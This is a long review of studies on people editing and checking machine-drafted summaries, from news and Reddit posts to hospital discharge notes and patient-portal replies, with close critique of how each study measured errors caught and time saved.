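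The researchers made 35 pairs of workspaces from the Crescent case, most with a change such as a new highlight or a moved document, and compared the new method with rewriting the whole report. Of the paragraphs the new method revised, 95% needed revision, compared with 75% for rewriting the whole report. However, the new method left 17% of the paragraphs that needed revision unchanged. Both methods carried only about two thirds of the user's changes into the report (68% and 69%), so an analyst can't assume that the model has acted on a mark she made.

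Flawed highlights and notes can also end up in the report. When Tang and colleagues tried a version without the planning step, it copied unclear notes into the report, such as "It is suspected that M is buying C-4 explosive from H", without saying who M and H were. They warn that the model can produce a plausible report even from a workspace that contains mistakes. The 2024 paper has a milder example. In a test where GPT-4o wrote a literature review, it turned a note that read only "800 examples" into "demonstrating usability with 800 examples", a claim the note did not support.

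People other than the researchers used the method in a later study. *Semantic Prompting* (Tang, Tahmid and colleagues, 2026) built it into a tool called S-PRISM and recruited 14 people through university mailing lists. Ten rated themselves proficient or expert at writing reports from several texts. In four tasks on the Crescent case, the participants had to get four groups, nine keywords, five insights about particular sections and two insights about the whole case into the report.

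Groups and notes worked more reliably than highlights. This fits the 2024 ordering, but it was partly because S-PRISM passed highlighted words to the model without their position in the workspace. Participants expected a word highlighted in one group to appear in that group's section, and it often didn't. Three ended up with incomplete reports on the keyword task. Six others noticed the problem and added notes saying where the words belonged. One wrote that a keyword "is missing in the generated paragraph". In the last task, two participants reorganised the report while adding their insights, and the model made the structural changes but left out some of the content.

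Thirteen of the 14 participants called the tool effective for revising a report, and Tang and colleagues describe the final reports as nearly perfect. But their score measured whether a report contained what the task required, which the researchers had decided in advance. The study therefore shows that people can steer the model towards a known target and often notice when it misses, but it doesn't test whether their own reading of the case would have been right.

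Both follow-ups used GPT-4o-mini, so neither shows how much a workspace helps a newer model. The benefit has probably shrunk, because a model that can group the documents correctly gains little from a person doing it first. In preliminary tests, Yousuf and colleagues found that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did substantially better on such cases without any guidance. A fair test would also need a new case, because the solution to this one has circulated for years and newer models may have seen it in training.

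### Using the layout to check the summary

The same laboratory has since used spatial layouts for checking finished summaries. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the source documents on a canvas next to the summary. In one layout, the documents that most closely match any summary sentence appear nearest to the summary, and their vertical position depends on which part of the summary they relate to. The other puts documents on similar topics close together and places each summary sentence among the documents that contribute most to it.

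In a user study, people judged summaries more accurately and with less effort with either layout than with a plain list of documents. All three versions had the same links between claims and evidence, so the improvement came from the arrangement. The improvement was clearest in tasks about which documents were relevant, and the first layout did best overall. The second layout can reveal omissions. In one example, a cluster of documents about dark matter and scramjet engines had no summary sentences near it, though the reader still has to decide whether that topic belonged in the summary.

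## Editing summaries of news and Reddit posts compared with writing them by hand

Many people correct a finished machine draft rather than guide it beforehand with highlights or a workspace. They could also write the summary themselves. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) compared editing with writing by hand, in what they call the first large experiment on post-editing summaries. For each document, they collected an untouched draft, an edited draft and a handwritten summary.

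### Seventy-two writers and 720 summaries

Lai and colleagues hired 72 freelancers with experience in writing, journalism or communication. Half summarised posts from "Today I F'd Up", a Reddit forum where people confess to embarrassing mistakes, and the other half summarised British news articles. The posts averaged 244 words and the articles 223.

Within each half, 12 people wrote summaries by hand, 12 edited drafts written by a model and 12 edited drafts written by people. Each person worked through ten documents. The researchers matched the groups for reading speed and did not tell the editors who or what had written the drafts.

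The model was Pegasus, a summarisation program from 2020, with one version trained on Reddit posts and another on news. The human drafts came with the two datasets and had not been written for an experiment like this. The Reddit drafts were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines that people add to their own posts. The news drafts were the journalists' opening sentences, which the dataset's makers had removed from the articles.

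A separate group of 113 people, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage of the main points and overall quality. For each document, they saw the handwritten summary, both drafts and both edited versions in random order. They were also shown two sentences from an unrelated text, to catch raters who weren't reading. Five people rated each summary.

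### Quality and time

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Edited drafts and untouched drafts | edited better (p < .01) | edited better (p < .01) |
| Handwritten summaries and edited model drafts | handwritten better (p = .03) | no significant difference |
| Handwritten summaries and edited human drafts | handwritten better (p < .01) | no significant difference |
| Untouched model drafts and untouched human drafts | model better (p = .02) | human better (p = .02) |

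Editing improved every kind of draft. For Reddit posts, though, summaries written by hand were rated higher than edited drafts. Handwritten summaries of news also had the highest average rating, but the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance (p = .08).

For news, the edited model drafts scored lower than the handwritten summaries on coverage (p = .01), although the overall ratings do not show this. Editors apparently did not add back everything Pegasus had left out. For Reddit posts, the edited drafts scored lower on both coverage and coherence. The paper's accuracy results for Reddit conflict, since the test across all three groups found no difference (p = .48) but the comparisons between pairs did (p = .01).

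Lai and colleagues also say that editing model drafts of news was faster than writing by hand, but their experiment did not establish this. Times differed significantly across the three news groups (p = .02), and the people editing model drafts were the quickest. But comparing three pairs of groups raises the chance of a fluke, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each pair. After this correction, no pair differed significantly, and the p-value for editing model drafts against writing by hand was .11. In a footnote, they predict that more participants would have made the result significant, which may be true.

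For Reddit posts, editing the TL;DR lines took significantly longer than writing summaries by hand (p = .03). Many of these lines were badly written or mentioned details that weren't in the post, and the editors found them harder to work with than the model's drafts. People spent an average of 34 minutes on their ten summaries. The paper doesn't mention a time limit, which physicians often face when they edit hospital summaries.

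All these tests may somewhat overstate the statistical significance of their results. Ten summaries by the same writer resemble one another, so they carry less information than ten summaries by different writers. The researchers used an ordinary analysis of variance, which ignores this unless they averaged each writer's results first, and they don't say that they did.

### The amount of editing barely tracked the quality of the draft

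Lai and colleagues tested whether editors changed bad drafts more than good ones, as they would if they corrected only what was wrong. They compared the quality ratings with the edit distance between each draft and its final version. On Reddit the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. On news it was −0.2, so editors did change worse drafts a little more, but this accounts for only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04).

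In this experiment, light editing did not reliably indicate good drafts, nor did heavy editing reliably indicate careful checking. This matters more for oversight than the ratings do, because an organisation that logs how much its reviewers change might draw either conclusion.

Two examples in the paper show how an error can survive editing. In one, a Reddit user at a pirate show asks a long-haired, tattooed man for a photograph, thinking he is one of the actors. The man, who has nothing to do with the show, starts swearing. In the Pegasus draft, he is a pirate. The editor changed most of the wording but kept this error, which loses the point of the story. The participant who summarised the same post by hand did not make this mistake.

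The other example is an article about the footballer Paulinho's move to Barcelona. The text that participants saw doesn't give the price. Both the Pegasus draft and the edited version say that Barcelona signed him for "an undisclosed fee", when the fee was €40 million, as one of the human texts says. Pegasus had trained on opening sentences that often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so it had learned to supply such details itself. (In both examples the paper seems to have swapped the labels of the drafts and the edited versions, but each error is in both.)

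Personal habit explains part of the weak correlation. Some participants changed a great deal whatever the draft was like, and others changed very little. One participant disliked the casual style of the Reddit drafts and rewrote all of them, explaining, "I just did it my way", and another ignored the drafts.

Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues had already seen such habits among doctors in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021). Three physicians listened to recordings of three mock consultations. For each consultation, they wrote part of the note themselves, then edited two models' versions and one by the doctor in the recording. One physician spent an average of 1 minute 23 seconds on each of the models' notes, and another averaged 3 minutes 37 seconds.

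Editing was usually faster than writing in this study. Across the consultations with complete timings, physicians took an average of 2 minutes 18 seconds to edit a model's note and 3 minutes 34 seconds to write their own. But they always wrote their own version first, so they already knew what the note should contain when they started editing. The averages also leave out one physician's third consultation, in which the physician found a draft so frustrating that they replaced it with their own note. Moramarco and colleagues add that doctors can check a note against their memory of the consultation, whereas someone editing a summary of a document has to read the document, which may use up the time saved.

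In the same group's larger 2022 study, Moramarco and colleagues found that editing time rose steeply with the number of errors in a note (a correlation of 0.83), which seems to contradict Lai and colleagues. However, the clinicians who edited the notes also listed the errors, so an error they overlooked added nothing to the error count or the editing time. The correlation therefore shows that people spend time on the errors they notice. Lai and colleagues' raters judged the drafts independently of the editors, so their study is the better test of whether editing responds to quality. The clinicians had also listened to each consultation and taken their own notes before they saw a draft, so they probably noticed more errors than the freelancers did.

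### Deferring to the draft

Some of the freelancers noticed that they relied too much on the drafts. One who worked on news said, "I would defer to the information given in the provided summaries", and reported changing a few things without adding anything major. Another said that having the draft there while summarising "clouded my memory" of the article. This person chose to read the article and write a summary before looking at the draft. Lai and colleagues suggest that future tools could offer this order as an option.

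Both of these participants were editing drafts written by people, although they didn't know it, so their deference had little to do with trust in machines. They deferred because a draft was already in the box and it took effort to think of something different.

Half of the people who summarised news said they lacked the context to understand some articles, compared with 8% of those who summarised Reddit posts. This was true even though a screening question admitted only people who rated their knowledge of British news at 4 or more out of 7. Articles about cricket and the British government were particularly difficult, and one person who wrote by hand found it "hard to determine what information to include".

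Lai and colleagues conclude that a draft is useful in such cases because the editor doesn't have to understand the whole document. A draft probably helps people finish the task, but someone who can't follow a cricket report is also unlikely to notice errors in the draft. The raters may have had the same difficulty, so similar ratings for edited and handwritten news summaries are weak evidence that the edited ones were as accurate. The experiment also can't show that background knowledge caused the different results for news and Reddit, because the two also differed in style and in the quality of the drafts.

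### Are people still better at summarising?

Pegasus was far weaker than today's models, and editors had plenty to fix in its drafts. Whether writing by hand still makes sense depends on how well people summarise compared with newer models, and 2026 studies had different findings on this.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 LLMs on 1,800 conversations, from short chats to film scripts and council meetings, and also scored the human-written summaries that came with the datasets. The human summaries contained 39% of the key facts, compared with 43% for GPT-4.1-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, and 82% for GPT-5. The conversations supported 82% of the statements in the human summaries and at least 91% of those in each model's summaries. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found human summaries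 more informative and faithful than those of five newer models.

In *Beyond Transcripts*, Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing by several people makes human summaries of phone calls as good as those of LLMs. They found no significant difference in informativeness.

| Study | Source texts | Human summaries | How the researchers judged them | Result for the human summaries |
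|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,800 conversations | from existing datasets, many only two or three sentences long | an LLM checked them against a list of key facts and the conversation | behind all 28 models |
| Liu and colleagues | novels, research papers, news, recorded talks and EU laws | from existing datasets, plus 120 new ones | people and LLMs rated them, and fact-checking programs could use the web | ahead on informativeness and faithfulness |
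| Chaparala and colleagues | 13 phone conversations | new, with up to four rounds of editing | an LLM counted facts that it had collected from the summaries | no significant difference after repeated editing |

Length explains much of the human summaries' poor result in Zhou and colleagues' study. For meetings, the list of key facts averaged 393 tokens (words or pieces of words), while human summaries averaged between 94 and 157, depending on the dataset. For interviews, the list averaged 265 tokens and the human summaries fewer than 50. The people who wrote the summaries were trying to be brief and had not been asked to cover the key facts, which an LLM listed years later. The models had no length limit. On medical conversations, where the human texts were proper clinical notes, those notes contained 82% of the key facts, a higher share than the summaries from 25 of the 28 models.

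One likely reason fewer of the human statements had support is that the judge accepted only what was in the conversation, and people often add things they know from elsewhere. Brevity doesn't explain the difference. Some of the medical notes came from the same 57 mock consultations that Moramarco and colleagues used. In their study, a senior clinician looked into two of the doctors' notes and found that the "incorrect" statements in one were medical conclusions that the doctor had drawn and the patient had never stated. In the other, the doctor had mistakenly written that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when only one child had been.

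Liu and colleagues' fact-checking programs could look for support on the web as well as in the source. Without the web search, the human score on research papers rewritten for the public fell below the models' average (0.69 against 0.74). On the other four kinds of text, people still scored about 0.06 higher. Counting support from the web therefore matters a good deal for popular science, where writers are supposed to explain things the paper leaves unexplained, but it can't account for the whole disagreement between the studies.

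The kinds of text also differed, since Liu and colleagues used no conversations. It is unclear how well Zhou and colleagues' LLM judge handles terse human writing, because they compared its judgments with people's only on LLM-written summaries.

Whether an editor should keep a true statement that the source doesn't support depends on the summary's purpose. Such a statement can add useful background to a news summary, but it is a problem in a hospital record because the next doctor can't tell where it came from.

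The care that people took probably matters most. Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new summaries. The writers had up to two hours for each and could consult reference works but not AI. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of text. On research papers, the lead in faithfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and it was larger for long papers than for short ones. Lai and colleagues' experiment showed the same split on a small scale. Pegasus's summaries beat the hastily written TL;DR lines from Reddit users but lost to those that freelancers wrote to a set of criteria.

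In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), even the specialists' summaries scored only slightly higher for correctness than those by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (9.14 against 9.12). The gap in usefulness was larger (8.14 against 7.34) but not quite statistically significant (p = .057). Raters preferred the specialists' summary in 26 of 50 cases.

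A model can also edit its own draft, which would be far cheaper than either kind of human work. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to check their drafts against the source for errors and omissions, then write corrected versions. People won 68% of the comparisons on faithfulness before this step and still won 64% after it. The models were current in spring 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

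### Several editors in a row

Because a single editor misses things, Chaparala and colleagues used several in turn. Their 18 annotators summarised 13 phone conversations of about five minutes each, some from the recording and some from a transcript. Other annotators then edited these summaries in up to four rounds. Each round had a new editor, who used the same kind of source as the original writer.

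To measure informativeness, the researchers gave an LLM all the summaries of a conversation and had it list up to 30 key facts. The LLM then counted how many of those facts each summary contained.

| Summary | Before editing | After one editor | After four editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the recording | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Written from the transcript | 38% | 44% | 39% |

The four LLMs scored between 30% (a very small Llama model) and 64% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Most of the improvement by human editors came in the first round of editing the recording-based summaries, which were short and had obvious gaps. Later rounds made no significant difference, nor did any round of editing the transcript-based summaries.

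People also seem to question someone else's text more than their own. Those who summarized a transcript and then heard the recording inserted and deleted only about 1% of their own summary, while colleagues who had both the transcript and the recording deleted 13% of it.

The claim that edited human summaries match those of LLMs is weaker than it sounds, because with only 13 conversations, even the gap between 48% and 64% was not statistically significant. The recording-based summaries also more than doubled in length during editing, so some of their gain came simply from including more content. A second group of annotators, with shorter training, did the repeated editing, and this change of annotators may explain part of the jump after the first round.

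The score also doesn't measure accuracy. The LLM took its key facts from the summaries, not the calls, so a detail that a writer invented could end up on the list and earn points.

Humans wrote the drafts in this study, and the drafts were often visibly incomplete, so editors could see where to start. An LLM's draft is usually fluent and looks finished, which makes its omissions harder to spot. Chaparala and colleagues list human editing of LLM drafts as future work.

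## Doctors editing summaries of hospital stays

Some hospitals now have doctors routinely edit LLM drafts, including drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that explains why a patient came in, how the staff treated her and how she was when she left. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of editing at NYU Langone, New York University's hospital system. Residents (doctors still in specialist training) had three minutes to correct each hospital course. An LLM had written half of the hospital courses, and the patients' doctors had written the rest.

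### How the model wrote its drafts

The drafts came from a tool that Epic, a maker of health-record software, offered its customers for testing in December 2023. The models of the time could not process all the notes from a long hospital stay at once, so the tool worked in stages. GPT-3.5 summarised every eligible note of more than 500 characters. GPT-4 combined these into a summary of each day and then described how each day differed from the one before. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the hospital course from the summarised admission note, the first day's summary, the daily differences and some patient data.

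Most facts had therefore been summarised three times before the last step. Small and colleagues report that these summaries of summaries often led to errors in the order of events. Suppose a note written on Thursday mentions a scan from Tuesday. If the summary of the note leaves out "Tuesday", the scan looks new in the summary for Thursday, and the list of daily differences may present it as Thursday's main event. The model that writes the final text isn't given the original note, so it can't correct the date.

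The team spent six weeks refining the prompt for the last step. They wanted the drafts to meet a standard written by eight of the hospital's physicians, which required a hospital course to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (their word for unsupported statements). This gave the model an advantage over the patients' own doctors, who had written their versions during ordinary work, because the residents later edited every text towards the same standard. At NYU Langone, the doctors' versions start as a running summary that staff add to during the stay and are expected to tidy up before discharge.

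### Ten minutes to read and three to edit

Small and colleagues randomly chose 100 general-medicine admissions of four to eight days. Ten residents volunteered as editors. For each patient, a resident spent ten minutes looking through the record, without the discharge narrative, and then had three minutes to improve each version of the hospital course. The residents saw the versions in random order and did not know who or what had written them.

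| Average per hospital course | Model's drafts | Physicians' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The residents changed an average of 617 characters in the model's drafts and 782 in the physicians' versions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .63). The share changed, which is edit distance relative to length, makes the model's drafts look better than these counts do, because the drafts were 25% longer than the physicians' versions.

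To estimate the change in meaning, the researchers used a language model trained on clinical notes that turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They then compared the lists from before and after editing:

change in meaning = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when the numbers in both lists have the same proportions, and lower when they differ. In the paper's example, a note about pneumonia is closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement, so the measure mostly captures subject matter. Both percentages are so small because two versions of the same summary always have nearly the same subject. Neither percentage is the share of facts that the residents changed. For example, deleting the "no" from "no acute bleeding" would probably hardly change the similarity.

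### More complete, with more unsupported statements

Eight attending physicians (senior doctors who supervise residents) then compared the two edited versions for each patient. They had not heard of the study, had the same ten minutes with the record and did not know who had written the originals. Two of them rated each pair, which gave 200 ratings. "Slightly better" scored 5 points and "significantly better" scored 10, with a positive score if the rater preferred the model's version and a negative score if they preferred the physician's.

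The model's versions scored an average of 3.00 points higher for completeness but 0.98 points lower for avoiding unsupported statements. Differences in concision and cohesion could easily have been due to chance, as could the difference in the overall score (1.70 on a scale from −40 to 40).

On unsupported statements, the 200 ratings break down as follows:

| Version with fewer unsupported statements | Ratings |
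|---|---|
| Physician's, significantly | 9 |
| Physician's, slightly | 43 |
| No difference | 129 |
| Model's, slightly | 16 |
| Model's, significantly | 3 |

(The paper gives only a total of 19 for the last two rows, but only the split shown here produces the reported average.) When the raters saw a difference, they rated the model's version worse in 52 of 71 cases, though usually only slightly.

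Small and colleagues treated the 200 ratings as independent because the two raters of each pair tended to agree. Agreement is a reason not to treat them as independent, since a second rating that repeats the first adds no information. Even if all the second ratings were redundant, leaving only 100, the average would still be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (0.98 ÷ (3.53 ÷ √100)), so the difference is probably real.

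The raters compared versions without counting errors, so "no difference" could mean that both versions were clean, that both had errors, or that the rater missed some. The study also didn't assess whether any error could have harmed a patient. In discussions afterwards, the attending physicians attributed many of the model's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, which suggests that a good part of the problem came from the summaries of summaries.

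### Why the residents changed less

Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the model's drafts were better than the physicians' versions. Lighter editing could also mean that the readers were less critical, and the study contains some evidence for both explanations.

The residents added 162 fewer characters to the average model draft and deleted 26 fewer, so most of the difference in editing was in what they added. Since the raters also found the model's versions more complete, the simplest explanation is that its drafts left out less information.

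That is little evidence about false statements, since an editor mostly deletes or rewords those. The residents deleted about as much from both kinds of text, but the model's versions still ended up with more unsupported statements. Either the model's drafts started with more of them, or the residents were worse at finding them there, or both.

Over-reliance is a plausible cause, but it can't have depended on knowing that a machine had written the text. Some residents may have guessed, because the model's drafts were all about the same length while the physicians' varied widely (standard deviations of 31 and 135 words). William Small, the study's lead author, said in the Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that AI can "convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". A polished text could also convince a reader who doesn't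 know who wrote it, much as Lai and colleagues' freelancers deferred to drafts by unnamed authors. Errors in the order of events are also hard to spot for anyone who wasn't there.

Heavy editing is also ambiguous in everyday use, because doctors add things that only they know. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 visits for which software had drafted a note from the spoken conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes doctors edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support, such as an observation nobody had said aloud. The residents in New York had never met the patients and had to work from the record, so the doctors who discharged those patients might well have made more changes to the same drafts.

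### Why the study gives no catch rate

We can't tell how many errors the residents caught, because nobody rated the drafts before they were edited and the researchers planted no errors in them. If the average edited draft had one unsupported statement left, the residents could have missed the only one in the original or caught three out of four.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many errors there might have been to catch. In that study, 22 attending physicians in San Francisco reviewed unedited hospital narratives for 100 stays of three to six days. They found an average of 2.91 errors (inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations) in the model's narratives and 1.82 in the physicians'. An editor who introduced no errors would have to fix 37% of the model's (1 − 1.82 ÷ 2.91) to match the physicians' average. The New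 York drafts came from a different system, so these figures can't replace the missing measurement.

Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that LLM drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The study's design doesn't fully support this claim. A second doctor had also spent three minutes correcting the physicians' versions used for comparison, which hospitals don't normally do. The raters never compared the edited model drafts with the physicians' uncorrected versions, so the study doesn't show whether the tool would make records better or worse than they are today.

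### The effect of the time limit

Three minutes is very little time to check a hospital course. Reading a 282-word draft takes more than a minute at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and typing 197 new characters takes about another minute at 40 words a minute. That leaves the resident less than a minute to decide what to delete and to check anything. By comparison, writing a whole discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to a news article from Stanford (2026).

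In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary published with the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) argue that a time limit was essential to imitate clinical conditions, but that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have kept the residents from noticing subtle errors. Small and colleagues accept that their limits may have been too tight and may have inflated the number of missed errors. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week could remember that the scan came before the operation, but one who took over the ward that morning would know the patient little better than the residents did.

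All the residents had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how many more errors they would have caught with extra time. A simple test would be to give some editors three minutes and others ten to edit the same drafts, then count the errors left. The result would help hospitals decide how much of the time a draft saves should be spent checking it.

### Links from each fact to the record

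After the study, NYU Langone and Epic changed the tool so that facts in a draft link to the clinical notes they came from. A doctor who doubts a date can now open the note instead of searching for it. This makes each check faster, so it should help most where the time limit caused the most problems.

Some evidence suggests that such links speed up reading. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a small pilot in which key details in summaries of heart-failure patients' records were linked to their sources. Physicians who relied on the summaries often finished reviewing the record faster and were no less accurate. The pilot tested how well physicians could use a summary, which is a different task from catching its errors.

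Links also only help doctors check what is in the draft, so they won't reveal a missing diagnosis. Citations might even make a draft look already checked, which could encourage the habit the hospital wants to prevent. Small told Becker's that the hospital also planned to train staff and run a randomised trial, with the tool switched on for some clinicians and off for others, to measure the quality of notes and the time spent on them.

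### An assistant for emergency discharge notes

A study at a large hospital in Seoul kept the unedited drafts. For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) further trained a small open model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on medical texts and 592 of the hospital's own emergency cases. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 other past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases, presented in a new order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

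The researchers also searched the 50 drafts for errors and found one unsupported statement. It described staff applying a splint and a dressing, which they had not done. Five of the six physicians removed it when they edited that draft, but the least experienced one left it in.

This is a catch rate of 83%, but it is based on a single error. Even if the six physicians are treated as independent tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. A treatment that never happened may also be easier to spot than a wrong dose or date, and all six had written their own note on the same patient earlier that day. The result still shows that a doctor who has just worked through a case can miss a false statement when reviewing its summary.

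Six drafts left something out. Song and colleagues found the same items missing from 21 of 36 notes that physicians had written by hand, and conclude that the items were not very important. That may be right, but the physicians who included them in the other 15 notes evidently disagreed. The paper doesn't report whether anyone added the missing items while editing. A doctor who would have left an item out herself is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft.

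One unsupported statement in 50 drafts is far fewer than Williams and colleagues found in GPT-4's emergency summaries, 42% of which had at least one. The Seoul task was narrower. The researchers chose which parts of the record the model could read and left out sources they considered unreliable. An ordinary program, not the model, inserted the standard advice to patients, which had been a common source of "hallucinations" in San Francisco. The two teams may also have judged errors by different standards.

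### Whether editing improved the drafts

Three other emergency physicians in Seoul rated the handwritten notes, the untouched drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which was which. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese trial, also compared all three kinds of text. It randomly assigned eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital either to edit drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, or to write by hand. Seventeen doctors completed a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients.

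| Average rating | Untouched draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: completeness (1–5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Seoul: correctness (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Seoul: conciseness (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Seoul: clinical usefulness (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Kyoto: discharge summaries (0–10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Kyoto: referral letters (0–10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

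In Seoul, editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. Comparing the edited drafts only with the handwritten notes would have hidden this drop. The drop is small, however, and may not be real. Each rater saw the same 50 drafts six times and could have started to recognise them. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed only in conciseness. The raters also agreed least about correctness.

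In Kyoto, the edited drafts scored almost two points higher than the unedited ones for discharge summaries and almost three points higher for referral letters. They also scored higher than the handwritten documents, but for discharge summaries this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for several documents coming from the same doctor (p = .12).

The two results are compatible, because a review can only add much if the draft needs much improvement. The Seoul model was trained on the hospital's own notes and made few errors. The Kyoto model was a general one that put facts from the record into a fixed template written by one of the researchers, so the doctors had to correct both content and style. They also spent longer editing. Editing a discharge summary took them about six and a half minutes, roughly a minute less than writing one, and editing a referral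 letter took almost a minute longer than writing one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The Kyoto ratings also have weaknesses. Only one specialist rated each case, and for three of the six cases that specialist had helped write the invented records. The specialists also correctly identified 76% of the handwritten discharge summaries, so the blinding was far from complete. And since the model's settings allowed almost no random variation, the 48 unedited summaries were probably close to six drafts repeated eight times. The trial is good evidence that editing improved these particular drafts, but because errors were not counted, it doesn't show what share of them the doctors caught either.

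### What newer drafts leave for the editor

The New York drafts came from models released in 2023. Mehri and colleagues compared 292 unedited drafts from a later version of Epic's tool with physicians' summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. This version used GPT-4o, which can read far more text at once than the earlier models. In most cases it received all the eligible notes in chronological order in a single request, so it didn't have to summarize summaries.

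The raters reported no invented statements in any of the 292 drafts, but Mehri and colleagues did not give them the patients' records. They could notice a statement that was medically implausible or conflicted with the physician's version, but they would have missed a believable invention. The raters in New York had the record, though only for ten minutes, so the two studies don't show that the newer tool produces fewer unsupported statements.

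A model with access to the original notes can still get the order of events wrong. When Golchini and colleagues first tried GPT-4o on emergency patients' earlier notes, it often described past events as part of the current visit, so they had to add three examples from similar patients to the prompt.

The clearest weakness of the Dutch drafts was that they left out information. They averaged 124 words, against 204 for the physicians' summaries. Twenty of them scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, which is the main thing such a summary should describe, and nine lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition. In New York, the model's drafts were longer and more complete than the physicians' versions. How much a draft leaves out therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the tool's makers set it up. The amount left out also changes the editor's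 job, since missing information is harder to spot than excess detail.

Mehri and colleagues switched editing off for their study to judge the model alone. In routine use, the hospital requires doctors to review and edit each draft, and the team is studying the results separately. In the study, both raters said they would not trust the draft in 9 of the 292 cases, about one in 32, so a doctor could review drafts for weeks without seeing a bad one.

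Doctors may check less as they come to trust a tool. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to write clinical documents, mostly through ChatGPT. They said they checked an average of 70% of its texts line by line, and those who trusted it more reported checking less (a correlation of −0.31). Almost two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Because respondents estimated their own checking, the true share may well be lower.

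## Errors that remain after doctors review drafted messages and visit notes

Researchers have planted errors in drafted replies to patients and counted how many the doctors left in. This directly measures what reviewers miss, although the replies are not summaries. The residents in New York also left unsupported statements in hospital summaries, but nobody knows how many the drafts had contained.

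### Four flawed drafts among eighteen

Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with the replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Typically an LLM drafts an answer, and the doctor edits and sends it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to edit drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. The physicians worked at 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Four of the drafts contained an error, as described in MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* and Medical Economics. One misspelt the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one understated the urgency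 of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

| Planted error | Physicians who missed it (of 20) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt medication | about 13 | about 35% |
| Outdated vaccination advice | about 13 | about 35% |
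| Possible blood clot, urgency understated | about 13 | about 35% |
| Ketoacidosis taken for a stomach bug | 15 | 25% |

Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 physicians missed each of the four errors, so the catch rates for the other three lie between 25% and 35%. They are probably at the top of that range. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average. The lowest total the range allows, with 15 misses for ketoacidosis and 13 for each of the others, is 54 out of 80, or 67.5%.

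With only 20 physicians, a measured catch rate of 35% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The experiment therefore can't show which of the four errors is hardest to spot.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each flawed draft unedited, while 13 to 15 missed each error. So at least four physicians edited each flawed draft but left the error in. A hospital that logged edits as proof of review would have counted those replies as checked.

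One of the 20 physicians corrected all four drafts. In a survey after the task, 15 (75%) agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 (90%) said they trusted them. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply containing a planted error, presumably without realising.

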